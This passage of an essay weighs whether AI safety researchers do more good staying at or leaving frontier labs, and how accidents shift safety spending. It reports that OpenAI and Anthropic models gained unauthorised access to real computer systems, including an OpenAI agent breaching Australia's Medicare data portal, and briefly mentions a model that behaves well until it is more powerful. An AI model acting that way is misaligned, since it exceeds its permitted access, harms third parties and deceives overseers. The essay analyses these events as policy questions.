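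Within a week of the resignation, Amodei called for a slowdown and promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, which led to METR's work there in October. This is the best evidence that a departure can win a concession from a company, but it isn't conclusive. Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had just had embarrassing accidents. He may already have been planning the announcement. Anthropic also gave up secrecy rather than revenue, and it kept building models.

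Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that the public won't demand restraint while it can't see what is happening inside these companies. METR doesn't have to sell a model, and its evaluators can see inside companies that give them access, so Benton had a good chance of being heard after leaving.

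A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged others to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their work wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because safety can conflict with making "the next model easier to ship". He was also recruiting safety researchers for efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he runs, which is trying to build safe AI.

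*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes the case for staying at safety-minded AI companies. It rejects "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that these companies must stop development even if others continue, and that their employees must quit. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, would prefer a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the leading companies to be ones that take alignment seriously and have the best possible alignment teams. Such a company, if it were six months ahead of its nearest careless rival, could spend those months on safety research, using models more advanced than anyone outside can study, and release its system just before the rival catches up.

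The plan depends on the company spending its lead that way. If safety researchers can't get one month's delay for an ordinary product, it is hard to see how they would get six for the most valuable product ever made. Alexander could reply that leaders who are frightened enough would delay without being forced. A different objection appears on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who think of themselves as the good guys speed up.

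Those who stay may also speak less freely than they expect. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) describes a pull towards cooperating with the leading labs, because so many of the jobs, mentors and funders in AI safety have ties to them. Junior researchers avoid criticising companies they might want to join. Even careful people adjust what they say a little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disclosed in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. He may simply have done this as a courtesy.

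Whether a safety researcher does more good by staying or leaving probably depends on the job. A researcher who can see evidence that nobody outside the company has, or who can refuse to approve a release, loses a lot of leverage by leaving. One who does profitable safety work that someone else would gladly take over may have more influence as an outside critic, and loses little by leaving. Researchers who stay can threaten to resign more than once, as long as managers believe them.

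### What accidents change

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which for OpenAI included Hugging Face's. Fortune reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Neither stopped sales at first, but OpenAI later held back Astra and accepted the extra cost of monitoring. No safety researcher there is known to have won such concessions by argument alone.

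Accidents remove the main weakness in a safety team's case, which is that nobody can prove the harm will happen. In Redwood Research's model, they raise the safety budget without anyone promising a profit. Accidents have also helped the people calling for outside pressure. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the July letter to OpenAI's security incident, and Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) described dozens of politicians demanding new rules after Coxon's resignation.

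The accidents seem to have increased safety spending more than safety teams' authority. OpenAI's leaders decided to hold back the model, and the company's safety staff still reported to a research executive. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access but did not give anyone a veto. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays Axios reporting that by November many employees at both companies thought their most capable models were too dangerous to release. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train them at all. Staff who persuade a company to keep a model from customers may not slow development much, because the company loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one.

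An accident also helps a safety team only if people know about it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't find out until September. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, safety staff could have used the breach as an argument only inside the company.

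Mandatory reporting would shorten that period. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports had not been enough and that governments needed the power to investigate. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a breach like the one in Australia might not qualify. If the duty were broader, a safety team could cite the law when a colleague suggests waiting.

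After an accident, companies put money into whatever has just gone wrong. Once agents had broken into other companies' computers, it became easy to justify spending on systems to monitor them. A researcher worried about biological weapons, or about a model that behaves perfectly until it is much more powerful, had no such incident to cite. The money for monitoring might even come out of that researcher's computing budget.

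The effect can also wear off. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators described a "silent safety" system at NASA, which budget cuts had left without enough staff, independence or authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but found only the remains of one. NASA had flown 87 successful shuttle missions between the two accidents, and the board thought people had come to see the flights as routine partly because skilled and dedicated staff had "made it look easy."
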